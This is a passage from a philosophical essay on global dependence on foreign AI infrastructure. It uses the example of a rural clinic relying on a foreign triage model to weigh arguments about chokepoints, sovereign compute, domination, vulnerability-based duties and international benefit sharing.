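In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain where such power comes from. They argue that large networks rarely grow evenly, and that a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could observe any inmate at any time. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their argument answers liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held that global networks make countries vulnerable to one another and so make coercion less effective.

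A government needs both authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. The cases Farrell and Newman studied differ in this respect. In financial messaging, the system through which banks tell each other about payments, the United States and its allies could both monitor messages and cut banks off. In 2012 European rules forced SWIFT, the Belgian company that runs the main network, to disconnect Iranian banks. On the internet, the United States could demand information from the companies at the hubs, but it lacked domestic institutions that could make them shut other countries out.

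A government can use a model behind an API both to obtain data and to cut off access. Every symptom a patient enters on the clinic's tablet passes through the company's computers, and the Cloud Act of 2018 lets American investigators demand data from American companies wherever they store it. With the access order of June 2026, Washington showed that it also had a tool for shutting foreigners out of a model, which it had lacked in the internet case.

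Keohane and Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs grew, and countries do get around chokepoints. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. But most countries lack the money and organisation that China has for smuggling on that scale. An export control aimed at a rival power may therefore restrict poor countries that aren't its target more than it restricts the rival.

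### The comparison with colonialism

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that technology companies treat data from people's daily lives the way colonial powers treated land, as free for the taking. Michael Kwet, who calls the pattern digital colonialism, compares foreign-owned digital infrastructure to the railways that colonial powers built to carry raw materials to the ports. *LLM Harms* (2025) describes the AI version of this pattern, in which training data flows north and southern countries rent compute back at premium prices.

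The obvious weakness of the comparison with colonialism is that nobody took the clinic by force. Couldry and Mejias accept that data companies don't use the violence of historical colonialism, and say they are comparing what colonialism achieved, the appropriation of resources, rather than its methods. That is reasonable, but violence was a large part of what made colonialism so wrong, so a comparison that leaves it out doesn't justify the full condemnation that the word "colonialism" implies.

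The comparison is more telling when it concerns accountability, because colonial subjects also lived under decisions they could not check. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Three audits in India found that commercial face and speech recognition services that performed well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices.

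Another audit, which the client never released, examined a Latin American country's system for predicting risks to children. The system scored 3.9 million children and in practice worked as a detector of poverty. It was a national system, however, so foreign ownership can't be the whole problem. (The paper comes from the Eticas Foundation, which carries out audits of this kind and has an interest in more of them.)

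### Compute North and Compute South

The best evidence for the claim about inequality is a count of where people can rent AI chips. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins took a census of six large cloud providers in October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres in one area) and record which of Nvidia's main AI chips customers could use there. They also interviewed ten experts to check and explain the results.

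They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent the chips in 101 of those regions, of which China had 27 and the United States 22, almost as many between them as the rest of the world. The three researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- The Compute North consists of the United States, China and 15 other countries. Their regions offered the A100 or H100, the chips most useful for training advanced models. Only nine regions had the H100, then the most powerful, and eight of these were American.
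- The Compute South consists of 13 countries whose regions offered nothing better than the V100, a chip from 2017 that is more suitable for running models than for training them.
- The Compute Desert is everywhere else. It includes several rich countries and all the poorest ones.

The census recorded which chips a region offered but not how many. It also left out Google's own AI chips, private clusters and government supercomputers. The experts thought that counting chips would probably widen the American lead. Interpreting the categories is a harder problem. Lehdonvirta told TIME that the names are just an analogy, and Taiwan shows why that caution is needed. Taiwan makes the chips that everyone else is short of, but it falls in the Compute South with Peru because its one region offered only V100s.

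A larger census in 2025 added three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that it found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. South Africa was the only African country on the list and Brazil the only South American one. The first census had also found V100 chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, but the 2025 census presumably no longer counted them. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

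A government can inspect and regulate a data centre on its territory, but the operator also answers to the government of its home country. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment value. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 per cent of the value. Among projects with a known operator, American companies therefore accounted for three quarters of the value.

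The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87 per cent of the world's cloud exports. In 2023 high-income countries bought 84 per cent of US cloud exports, and low-income countries bought approximately none. So rich countries are the most dependent on American clouds, while the poorest are mostly absent from the market. These figures support two complaints, that some countries depend on foreign infrastructure and that others have no access to it, and the remedies for them conflict. The connected clinic illustrates the first complaint, and the clinic ten kilometres up the road illustrates the second. A critic who makes both complaints has to explain how the second clinic should get connected without also becoming dependent on foreign infrastructure.

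### Sovereign AI as a product

The usual answer is AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use and govern AI on its own terms. Governments now spend heavily on it, and much of the money goes to the companies they want to rely on less. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been telling governments since 2023 that every country needs sovereign AI. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls the resulting business "sovereignty as a service".

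*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, examines what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI. By June 2026, Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI work, in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships. The cloud companies offer customers several degrees of separation from the provider. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. In France, local companies operate clouds built on Google's and Microsoft's technology. The most cautious customers, such as intelligence agencies, can buy systems with no connection to the provider's global network.

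The study found that these products give countries more control over their data, and many give local developers their first access to advanced chips. But they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the suppliers. A country that builds on Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of its software to switch to a rival's. OpenAI adapts its models to local languages but doesn't let its partners inspect or modify the underlying systems. Microsoft and Amazon promise to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an implicit admission that American law still applies to them. The most viable rivals to these companies are also American, so the US government could still intervene if a country changed supplier to one of them.

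These products do offer some protection. A hospital is safer from some foreign demands if its records stay in the country under a local operator. But a country that buys an American AI factory for protection from the US government gets much less than the product's name suggests.

### The wrong of being able to cut someone off

The critics have so far described unequal power, which isn't always wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why it might be wrong even when nobody misuses it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kindly master never gives an unwelcome order. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly unfree, because he lives as he likes only with his master's permission. Pettit therefore rejects the common view that freedom is the absence of interference, which implies that the slave is free as long as the kindness lasts. He argues that freedom requires that nobody have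 the power to interfere with a person at will, and he calls being subject to such a power "domination".

Suppose the clinic's access to its triage model is cheap, and in ten years the company has never raised the price or had an outage. Patients with meningitis no longer wait behind patients with colds. The company can still end the contract whenever it likes, its government can order it to, and nobody at the clinic has any say in either decision. On Pettit's view, the clinic isn't free of the company or the government, however well they have served it.

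One objection is that the company wouldn't interfere with the clinic by leaving, since it would only stop providing a service. Pettit, however, thinks a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine does interfere with the customer. The need and the lack of an alternative seem to make the difference, because nobody would say the same of a pharmacist who refused to sell shampoo. So the clinic has a stronger complaint than the advertising agency, though its complaint would be much weaker if another model were available.

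Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the chance of a cut-off is one in ten thousand each year, the clinic can plan almost exactly as if there were no risk, and calling the clinic unfree seems exaggerated. Pettit would reply that a low probability is not worth much if it depends on the powerful party's goodwill, and that people in this position learn to please. The doctor might hesitate to complain publicly that the model handles her patients' dialect badly. Her government might hesitate to tax the company, or might copy American export policy in return for better access. Pettit's reply seems right about governments, which have a lot to lose. But flattery would be pointless for a clinic the company has never heard of, so Carter and Kramer have the stronger argument about the clinic's daily life. Their argument is weaker about its security,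 since a clinic that nobody thinks about can lose its service without anyone deciding to harm it.

The more serious difficulty is that this kind of dependence is everywhere. The clinic's patients depend on its only doctor, who knows far more than they do and would be hard to replace. Yet it would be odd to say that she dominates them. If she refused to treat a bleeding man because he voted for the wrong party, she would break the law and her profession's rules, and the other people in the waiting room would object. These constraints protect her patients even though they still depend on her, so nobody proposes teaching them all medicine.

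Pettit can accept all this, because his complaint is about power that the people under it can't control, and rules can control power. But if the critics' objection is to an unchecked power to cut the clinic off, then checking that power is a remedy, and the clinic may not need a national model.

A national model could even make things worse for the clinic. Under AI sovereignty, the clinic's own government, rather than a foreign one, can cut off its access. An independent state can still dominate its people, and some governments are more likely than any foreign one to use this power against their own citizens. OpenAI's first major foreign partner for data centres was the United Arab Emirates, which the research organisation Freedom House rates as "not free".

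A person can be dominated without being wronged. The kindly master wrongs his slave by keeping him when he could free him. The company, by contrast, can't repeal its government's export laws, so it doesn't wrong the clinic merely by being subject to them. It does wrong the clinic if it could easily limit its own power, for example with a contract that rules out sudden withdrawal, but chooses not to.

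### What reliance can bring

Critics can also understate what people gain. Imagine a school in Sierra Leone, where neither census found any AI chips to rent. One teacher has sixty pupils in her maths class. A foreign company offers the school a tutoring model that runs abroad and costs almost nothing. With it, the pupils learn in a term what used to take a year.

Real tutors may do much less than this invented one. But if one worked even half as well, telling the parents to wait for a national alternative would be hard to justify.

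The example doesn't refute the critics, since Cardoso and Faletto never denied that dependent countries could gain. If the strongest pupils gained most, it would even support a worry about inequality within the country. But a foreign service is much less dangerous to rely on when it leaves skills behind or when the people it assists keep their jobs. If the foreign company withdrew the tutor tomorrow, the pupils would keep the maths they had learned, and their teacher would still be in the classroom. The clinic is more vulnerable because it would keep nothing from the triage model if the supplier withdrew it, and nobody replaced the triage nurse when she retired.

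### Alternatives to self-sufficiency

Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, calls self-sufficiency a "logistical impossibility" for most countries because AI requires so much money and specialisation. Even the United States can't make its best chips without Taiwan. Brookings (2026) instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government lists what it depends on at each layer, spreads its purchases among several suppliers and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them.

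Having several suppliers reduces dependence, but less than their number suggests. A clinic with contracts at two American companies can switch if one cuts it off, but the US government could order both to stop serving it. To guard against that, the clinic needs a supplier under another jurisdiction or a model that no supplier can withdraw.

Open-weight models come closest to this. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) points out that people worldwide already run models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and that a government would have to police every developer to stop this. If the clinic keeps such a model on its own computer, the American company and its government lose most of their power over the clinic, even if it never uses the copy. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* adds that such alternatives also limit Washington's leverage,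 which lasts only while American models are much better and the terms are good enough that allies prefer to stay.

These are good replies to the claim that countries must choose between dependence and doing without. They work best for countries that can afford engineers and hardware. They help a one-doctor clinic less, because it may have nobody to install the spare model or check whether it still sorts children correctly after an update. For users like this clinic, much depends on whether the company and its government owe them any duties.

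### Goodin on vulnerability

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argues that dependence creates duties, whereas the critics tend to treat it as a reason to doubt talk of mutual obligation. He begins with the special duties that most people accept, such as those of parents to children, doctors to patients and friends to each other. Goodin thinks the common explanation, that people take these duties on voluntarily, explains too little, because children have claims even on parents who never planned to have them. In his view, each case involves one person whose interests are especially vulnerable to what another does. The more A can affect B's interests, the stronger A's responsibility to protect them. Since foreigners can also be vulnerable to people's choices, the same principle gives people duties abroad.

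If Goodin is right, the company's responsibilities increased when the triage nurse retired. The clinic's dependence is then a reason to think the company owes it something, and the evidence critics cite about chokepoints also supports the claim that such duties exist.

One worry is that this rewards carelessness. A clinic that kept a nurse on staff would have a weaker claim than one that didn't, and a government that never planned for a cut-off would have the strongest claim of all. Under Goodin's principle, duties depend on who is vulnerable now, not on how they became vulnerable. That seems right in an emergency, but less attractive as a rule for allocating costs. The company might have to keep the service running this month, while the clinic's own government might have to pay for the new nurse because it let a basic service depend on a contract that anyone could end.

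The second clinic's patients would also do much better if the company chose to serve them, so in one sense they are just as vulnerable to its choices. Goodin can answer that many people could help the second clinic, with a nurse, a printed protocol or a model of some kind, whereas for the next few months only the company can keep the first clinic's queue in order. Connection thus shifts a responsibility that many had shared onto one party, and may not create a new one. That fits his theory well, but it doesn't support the view that sharing infrastructure is itself the source of the duty.

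Goodin doesn't think that kindness from the strong is a good enough response to every vulnerability. A relation of dependence invites exploitation, he argues, when it has four features together:

1. The power in the relation is unequal.
2. The weaker party needs what the relation provides in order to protect vital interests.
3. The weaker party can't get it anywhere else.
4. The stronger party has discretion over whether to provide it.

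Removing any one of these features removes the danger. He used the argument to defend the welfare state, which gives people in need legal entitlements so that they don't have to please a benefactor. His view is close to Pettit's. The relationship between the patients and their doctor has the first two features and perhaps the third, but the rules of medicine remove most of the fourth. The relationship between the clinic and the company has all four.

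### Notice, continuity and help to leave

The company could therefore meet its responsibility by giving up some discretion or making itself easier to replace. It would have roughly three kinds of duties.

The first duty is to give users notice before withdrawing a model, and how much notice the company owes depends on how long the user needs to find a substitute. A month is too little for a clinic whose nearest substitute is a nurse who would need six months' training, but a week may be plenty if the clinic already has a good open-weight model. An advertising agency could fairly get the standard notice period. The duty can't be absolute, because a company that discovers a dangerous flaw may have to act the same day.

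A company that must withdraw a model at once can often keep a clinic's service running on an older or more limited one, and triage rarely needs the newest model. If a government forces the withdrawal, the government is better placed than the company to provide continuity, since it can exempt hospitals and clinics or license them quickly. A duty of continuity lasts only until the clinic has had a fair chance to make other arrangements.

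The duty to help customers leave is the least familiar of these duties and probably the most important. The company could return patients' records in a form that other systems can read, and document how it has configured the model so that a rival could reproduce the setup. It could also avoid terms that penalize the clinic for keeping a second supplier. Governments can secure some of this themselves by requiring portability in their contracts, as Brookings suggests. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries without frontier labs pool just enough compute to make their dependence reversible, without trying to match the leaders. For a small country, this looks more useful than a flagship AI factory that only one company can maintain.

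These duties cost money, and a company that owes every customer six months' notice may decide that small clinics in poor countries aren't worth serving. Clinics that already have the service would then gain security at the expense of those that are refused it. This is a reason to match the duties to the stakes and keep their cost low. Returning records in a standard format costs little per customer, but guaranteeing service through a political crisis could cost a great deal, so it makes sense for governments or insurers to share that cost.

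### When obligation entrenches a supplier

A critic may still suspect that talk of duty serves the supplier's interests. Colonial powers often described their rule as a duty. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations called the well-being of peoples in the former German and Ottoman territories a "sacred trust of civilisation" and gave Britain, France and other states the task of governing them. Some of the officials involved were no doubt sincere, but the governing states decided when the territories were ready for independence and were usually slow to grant it.

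AI companies have a similar incentive. A promise to resist suspension orders is worth having, but it also helps a company persuade governments not to build alternatives. A government that trusts the promise has less reason to train its own engineers, so after a few years it depends on the promise more. The supplier's home government can also use access to pressure other countries while presenting it as generosity. The supplier therefore shouldn't decide what the duties require, but the duties may still be real, just as orphans still need guardians even though some guardians abuse their role.

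This view also gives a reason to rank helping clients leave above guaranteeing continuity of service. Suppose the company keeps its promise of continuity for twenty years. The queue moves quickly, but by then nobody in the town remembers how to sort patients by hand, so the clinic is more dependent than when the promise began. If the company had put some of that effort into helping the clinic keep a trained nurse and a backup model, the clinic might still renew the contract every year, but it would be able to refuse.

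## Duties that would hold without shared infrastructure

The clinic's patients would need somebody to sort the queue even if no foreign company had sold the clinic a model. Several philosophers think that people like them would still have a claim on the makers of advanced technology, because of their needs or simply because they are human. If they are right, reliance, trade and chokepoints may add little to what AI companies and their governments owe people abroad.

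### Everyone's claim to benefit

The tree of knowledge is one of five grounds for what the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call their Central Claim, that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. People benefit materially when they receive a share of the financial returns or get a good or service, either directly or through a hospital or government. A farmer without electricity wouldn't benefit materially from being free to visit a website. An advanced technology is one that transforms many areas of life, as the steam engine did, and can do enormous good. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect AI to meet this definition but accept that their claim may not cover it if it doesn't.

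They also say that the benefits "belong to the world", which makes the claim sound more radical than it is. Under this claim, nobody gains a say in how labs run their models, and inventors and investors may still earn more than other people. It rules out only a right to keep all the benefit. A lab that sold a useful model cheaply in every country might comply without giving anything away. How much more the lab must do depends on the grounds for the claim, and four of the five would hold however the lab had built the model.

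### Human rights and the benefits of science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed it because they thought economic development required access to science. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, includes a similar right in Article 15. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) concludes from the treaty that closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries is a duty of international cooperation, not charity.

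But a country could share in the benefits of science through vaccines and textbooks without using a frontier model. Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of people who make discoveries, so a lab could cite it too.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue mainly from the basic needs behind everyone's right to adequate food, health care, education and shelter. In their view, if a technology is the only way to meet one of these needs, as a drug may be in an epidemic, its owner must make it available. They admit that AI may not yet meet this condition in many ordinary uses, and suggest a weaker one, that the technology need only be the best feasible means. Mobile phones, for example, helped people in poor countries earn a living and get health care without waiting for slow institutional reforms.

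Under the strict condition, the clinic's patients have a right to triage but not to the model, since a trained nurse would do as well. Under the weaker one, they may have a right to the model if their government can't pay a nurse and nobody else will, but only until someone hires one.

This duty could also grow, because what counts as a decent minimum rises with technology. A clinic without antibiotics fails its patients today, though nobody had a right to antibiotics in 1800. If models come to catch many illnesses that doctors miss, adequate care may come to include the use of those models. Even then, the duty ends once people have enough for a decent life, so it gives the advertising agency no claim.

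### Doing a great deal of good cheaply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) recounts an example from the philosopher Peter Singer in which a passerby could easily save a small child drowning in a shallow pond, and plainly must do so. Singer argues that distance makes no difference to the principle, so people in rich countries must also help strangers abroad.

The second, similar ground in Gabriel and Kasirzadeh is that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Developers of advanced technology are often in that position. This duty is broader than the one based on human rights because it covers any benefit, including a better maths tutor for pupils who already have a good school.

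Frontier models are expensive to build, but defenders of a duty that doesn't depend on shared infrastructure reply that the cost is small relative to what the world could gain. That reasoning would justify requiring almost any sacrifice from one company, since almost any such sacrifice is small next to a gain for billions of people. It leads back to the morality they had tried to avoid, on which everyone must always do the most good possible.

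It would be better to count only the cost of sharing a finished model, which is small for each extra user. If the clinic could never have paid, the company doesn't lose a sale by giving it access. This supports free access for the poorest users but not for everybody, because the company built the model expecting to sell it to those who could pay.

Beneficence is also a weak basis for saying that any particular recipient has a claim to help. A rich woman who gives nothing to charity may act wrongly without owing her money to any particular charity. And if the aim is to do good, AI has no special place, so a company that could save more lives by buying mosquito nets than by giving away its model should buy the nets.

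### The unfairness of birthplace

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where to be born, and many people think it unfair for some to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh infer that the fortunate should use advanced technology to make people's chances in life less unequal. This reason applies for as long as birthplace makes a large difference to those chances, whatever caused the difference, even if everyone already has a decent minimum.

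The fortunate should share technology rather than money, the argument goes, because technology is unusually effective and rich countries aren't sending enough money. Both points may be true, but they support sharing AI only as a means to a fairer chance in life, so people wouldn't have a claim to AI itself if something else worked better.

Simon Caney has the clearest example of unfairness without contact. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, two economic systems never interact, though people in each know the other exists. One system is rich and the other is extremely poor. Two people, one in each system, have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard. Caney sees no reason why one should have so much more than the other.

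The usual reply is to imagine that the world has become perfectly just when the lost island of Atlantis rises from the sea. Each Atlantean owns a few diamonds and is richer than the average person elsewhere. It seems odd to say that the island's appearance makes the world unjust, or that the Atlanteans must hand over diamonds until everyone is equal.

The poor in Caney's example are desperate, whereas nobody in the second story lacks anything important. The two examples suggest that the lottery of birth troubles people mainly because some do so badly in it. But suppose the Atlanteans had a medicine that let them live to 150, and could give everyone the recipe without losing anything. Keeping it to themselves would look very bad, even if everyone else lived comfortably to 80. AI may be more like the medicine than the diamonds. Still, the medicine is so easy to share that the example may only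 show again how strong the duty of beneficence is.

### Injustice in the world economy

The remaining ground for these duties is the world economy, which combines cooperation on a vast scale, enforced rules and effects that people can't avoid. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, much as Beitz did, that its terms must therefore be fair, and that those terms fail even undemanding standards of fairness.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge points out that whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil and borrow in its name, and other countries will treat the sale as valid and the debt as binding on its people. This rewards coups and helps dictators stay in office, while rich countries get the oil. He concludes that rich countries are harming the poor, not merely failing to help them.

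In replies summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Patten and Mathias Risse object that harm requires a baseline. Most people throughout history were very poor, so contact with rich countries may have made the poor better off than they would otherwise have been. Pogge answers that the right comparison is with other rules that countries could feasibly adopt. That seems right, since an employer who cheats his workers can't defend himself by saying that they used to be unemployed. Economists still have to work out how much better the feasible rules would be.

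AI companies didn't write the rules on oil sales, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply Young's view of shared responsibility to them. On that view, those who have the most power or gain the most bear the most responsibility, and AI companies fit both descriptions. But the natural remedy for a bad rule is to change it, and a free triage model does nothing to stop a dictator from selling oil. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that governments aren't changing the rules, so others must do what they can in the meantime. The companies' duty on this ground is therefore a stopgap that would shrink if governments did their part.

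### Rawls's limited duty of assistance

John Rawls, whose difference principle Beitz had tried to extend to the world, rejected the extension in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). One of his eight principles for relations between "peoples", which are roughly nations with their own governments, is a duty to assist "burdened societies", whose poverty or weak institutions prevent them from having a just or decent government. The duty ends once a society can govern itself decently and respect basic human rights, however much richer other societies are. Rawls also thought that a country's prosperity depends mainly on its political culture, so he expected advice on institutions to help more than money.

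To show why help should stop at the target, Rawls imagines two societies with the same wealth and population. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable to tax the first to benefit the second, because each chose freely.

In an AI version of this case, one country puts its spare money into engineering degrees and power stations in 2010, while its neighbour chooses earlier retirement. By 2026 the first has a thriving AI industry, and the second asks for a share of it. Many people would sympathise with the first country if it refused.

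Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, replies that the people who bear the consequences of such a choice often had no part in it. A girl born in the second country in 2016 didn't vote for early retirement. Within a state, Rawls would never let her parents' failure to save deprive her of a fair start, and Pogge sees no good reason to treat her differently because it was her country that failed to save. He accepts that a self-governing society should bear more of the consequences of its decisions than others do, but not that it should bear all of them.

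The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan observes in *Critical Notice* (2001) that the example relies on a distinction between choice and circumstance. It therefore counts only against compensating countries for their own choices. Most countries without a frontier lab never had the money to build one, so they didn't choose leisure instead.

Tan adds that calling help a duty of humanity assumes that the present distribution of wealth is just. On that assumption, the giver is giving away its own property and may attach conditions. When the company offered the clinic three free months in exchange for patient records, it was acting as the owner of something it didn't have to share. If the clinic had a claim of justice to those three months, the company had no right to ask for anything in return.

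These replies weaken Rawls's example more than his idea of a cut-off. *Global justice without end?* defends the cut-off but argues that Rawls sets the target too low, and that assistance should continue until a society respects the right to an adequate standard of living. The difference matters to the clinic, whose country may have a decent government that is too poor to train triage nurses. With the higher target, Rawls's duty comes close to the duty based on human rights.

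### The right to keep what one makes

Libertarians deny that even this much is a matter of justice. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people own themselves and their labour, and that what they make or buy without wronging anyone is theirs. He held that a government that takes some of it to achieve a fairer distribution treats them as partly the property of others. On this view, a lab that paid its engineers and bought its chips honestly may sell its model or refuse to share it with anyone.

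Later libertarians have applied such ideas globally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van der Vossen and Jason Brennan argue that economic freedom would make the world richer than any attempt to narrow the gap between rich and poor, and Loren Lomasky and Fernando Tesón say that secure property rights everywhere would greatly reduce poverty. These are partly predictions, and someone could accept them and still think that rich countries must help people who remain poor under free markets.

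Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that owning oneself is very different from owning a thing. Owning a thing gives everyone else a duty to leave it alone, and it is hard to explain how one person's labour could impose that duty on the whole world. This argument works well against patents, which bar people in other countries from using an idea even if they think of it themselves. It works less well against a lab that keeps a model on its own computers, since the lab only asks outsiders not to break in.

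A better answer, which also applied to Nozick's objection to fair play, is that a duty can exist even if nobody may enforce it. A lab that withheld its model from people who would die without it would act terribly, even if no government could rightly seize the model.

AI powers may not like that the libertarian argument also rules out some export controls. If the company may do as it pleases with its model, it may sell to the clinic, and a government that forbids the sale interferes with the property rights of both. Libertarians might allow a ban to stop an attack, but they couldn't accept one meant to protect a national lead.

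### A clinic with no link to foreign AI

The clinic ten kilometres up the road is an imperfect comparison, because it has the same government as the first clinic and the company may have used its records. Suppose instead that an identical clinic is in a country that foreign AI hasn't reached. Its triage nurse also retired two years ago, and the government couldn't afford to replace her. Nobody in the country uses a foreign model, labels data or mines minerals for chips.

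The patients of both clinics have the same needs and were equally unlucky in where they were born. A triage model would do as much good in either clinic. If the second country sells coffee and borrows money abroad, it is also subject to the same unfair economic rules. All four grounds therefore apply equally to both clinics. If there are no other grounds, shared AI infrastructure makes no moral difference. Beitz ran into this difficulty when he conceded that his global principles needn't depend on cooperation.

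One reply is that the infrastructure creates no duty but makes an existing one easier to fulfil. The company can serve the first clinic for a few dollars a month, whereas the second needs a reliable power supply, an internet connection and someone to install the system. Suppose that $20,000 would either connect one such clinic or pay for triage at twenty that already have a connection. Someone who wants to do the most good will choose the twenty. But if donors reason this way every year, the unconnected clinic will never get anything, even though its patients have the same rights as those who live near a cable. Low cost is a good reason to help the first clinic sooner, but it doesn't show that its claim is stronger. The expense of connecting the second clinic is also a poor excuse for companies that chose where to build.

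The infrastructure may also determine who must act. Under Goodin's principle, that was the company that already runs the first clinic's triage. If a child is drowning in deep water and twenty people are standing on the bank, the one with a rope must throw it, although the rope isn't why the child should be saved. The others may still have to share the cost. The unconnected clinic is worse placed because no one stands out as best able to help it, so every government can truthfully say that others could help just as well. Its patients need governments to agree on which of them will help.

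Neither reply gives the first clinic a claim that the unconnected clinic lacks. To see whether it has one, suppose that both governments hire excellent triage nurses, the world economy becomes fair and birthplace no longer matters much. The first clinic still uses the model on its night shift and pays a year in advance. A month later, the company ends the service without notice and keeps the money. The clinic has a complaint even though no patient is harmed, and the advertising agency would have the same complaint in the same position. The unconnected clinic has no such complaint because the company has never dealt with it.

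Connection can add a modest duty of fairness, which covers honest terms, notice and perhaps a hearing, but doesn't entitle the clinic to a share of the company's profits. This duty isn't specific to AI, since a supplier of X-ray film could wrong a clinic in the same way. AI infrastructure matters here because it puts so many people in one-sided relationships with so few suppliers.

### Risse's several grounds of justice

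These replies are compatible, provided that justice doesn't have a single source. The German-born philosopher Mathias Risse has worked out the fullest theory of this kind. A ground of justice, in his terms, is a feature of a group of people that makes principles of justice apply among them. Risse (2012), in *A Précis of On Global Justice*, lists five grounds and gives each its own principle:

| Ground | What justice requires |
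| --- | --- |
| Membership in a state | Equal basic liberties, fair opportunity and Rawls's difference principle |
| Common humanity | Enough for everyone to lead a distinctively human life |
| Collective ownership of the earth | A chance for everyone to meet basic needs from its resources and spaces |
| Membership in the global order | Enough for everyone to enjoy the human rights that this order must secure |
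| The trading system | No gains at the expense of people whose work is underpaid or whose rights someone violated |

Some of these grounds depend on a relation and some don't, so Risse can accept part of both relational and non-relational views. He classes duties based on common humanity as duties of justice because he thinks they are too stringent to count as charity. *Against Relationalism in Global Justice Theory* (2014), a critical essay on his work, describes these duties as "thin" because they secure a decent life for everyone but not equality between countries.

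On Risse's view, both clinics can claim enough for adequate care, but not an equal share of American wealth. The first clinic also has a claim under the trade principle if the company paid too little for the clinic's records. But that principle protects people who produce goods and services for export, and the clinic is mainly a customer. Its complaint about losing the service without notice doesn't fit any of the five grounds very well. Risse says his list may be incomplete, and one could add shared AI infrastructure to it. That seems unnecessary, because the complaint is already explained by our ordinary duties not to mislead people or abandon those we have encouraged to rely on us.

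Duties that rest on different grounds can compete for the same money, so Risse ranks them. In his ranking, a government must first secure an adequate set of basic liberties for its own citizens. Human rights and basic needs abroad come next, ahead of perfecting those liberties and reducing inequality at home. He presents this order as his own considered judgment, and someone who gives more weight to fellow citizens could reverse parts of it. If he is right, a rich country can't put off helping the unconnected clinic until its own society is fully just.

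He also argues that an institution with a narrow purpose can have wide duties. Everyone in the trading system is also a human being and a co-owner of the earth, so the WTO must serve the principles that go with those grounds as far as trade allows. It therefore has duties to people in countries that aren't members. By the same reasoning, an international body that governments set up to manage access to AI would have duties to the unconnected clinic, even if the clinic's country had never joined.

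## What a duty to share benefits would require, and of whom

A government that accepted a duty towards the unconnected clinic could send it a computer, a free subscription to a triage model or money. The right choice depends on why the government owes the clinic anything.

### Resources, access or money

The Centre for the Governance of AI report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that rich countries and companies can share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and some of the money that AI earns.

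The resources are compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could pool chips, much as European states pool money for physics at CERN, and let developers in poor countries apply to use them. Donors could pay for cloud credits or training centres. Sharing these resources would not help patients this year, but it best answers the complaint about dependence, because a country with its own engineers can adapt models to its languages and has an alternative if a foreign supplier leaves. It would also help the countries that, in James's view, trade rules keep in low-paid work.

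Each resource is of little use without the others. A ministry may receive a rack of chips and have nobody to run them, because skilled people leave. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. With cloud credits, the ministry at least has no chips of its own sitting idle. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage of cloud compute that the provider can adjust or withdraw it as needed, but for a country worried about dependence, this is its main drawback.

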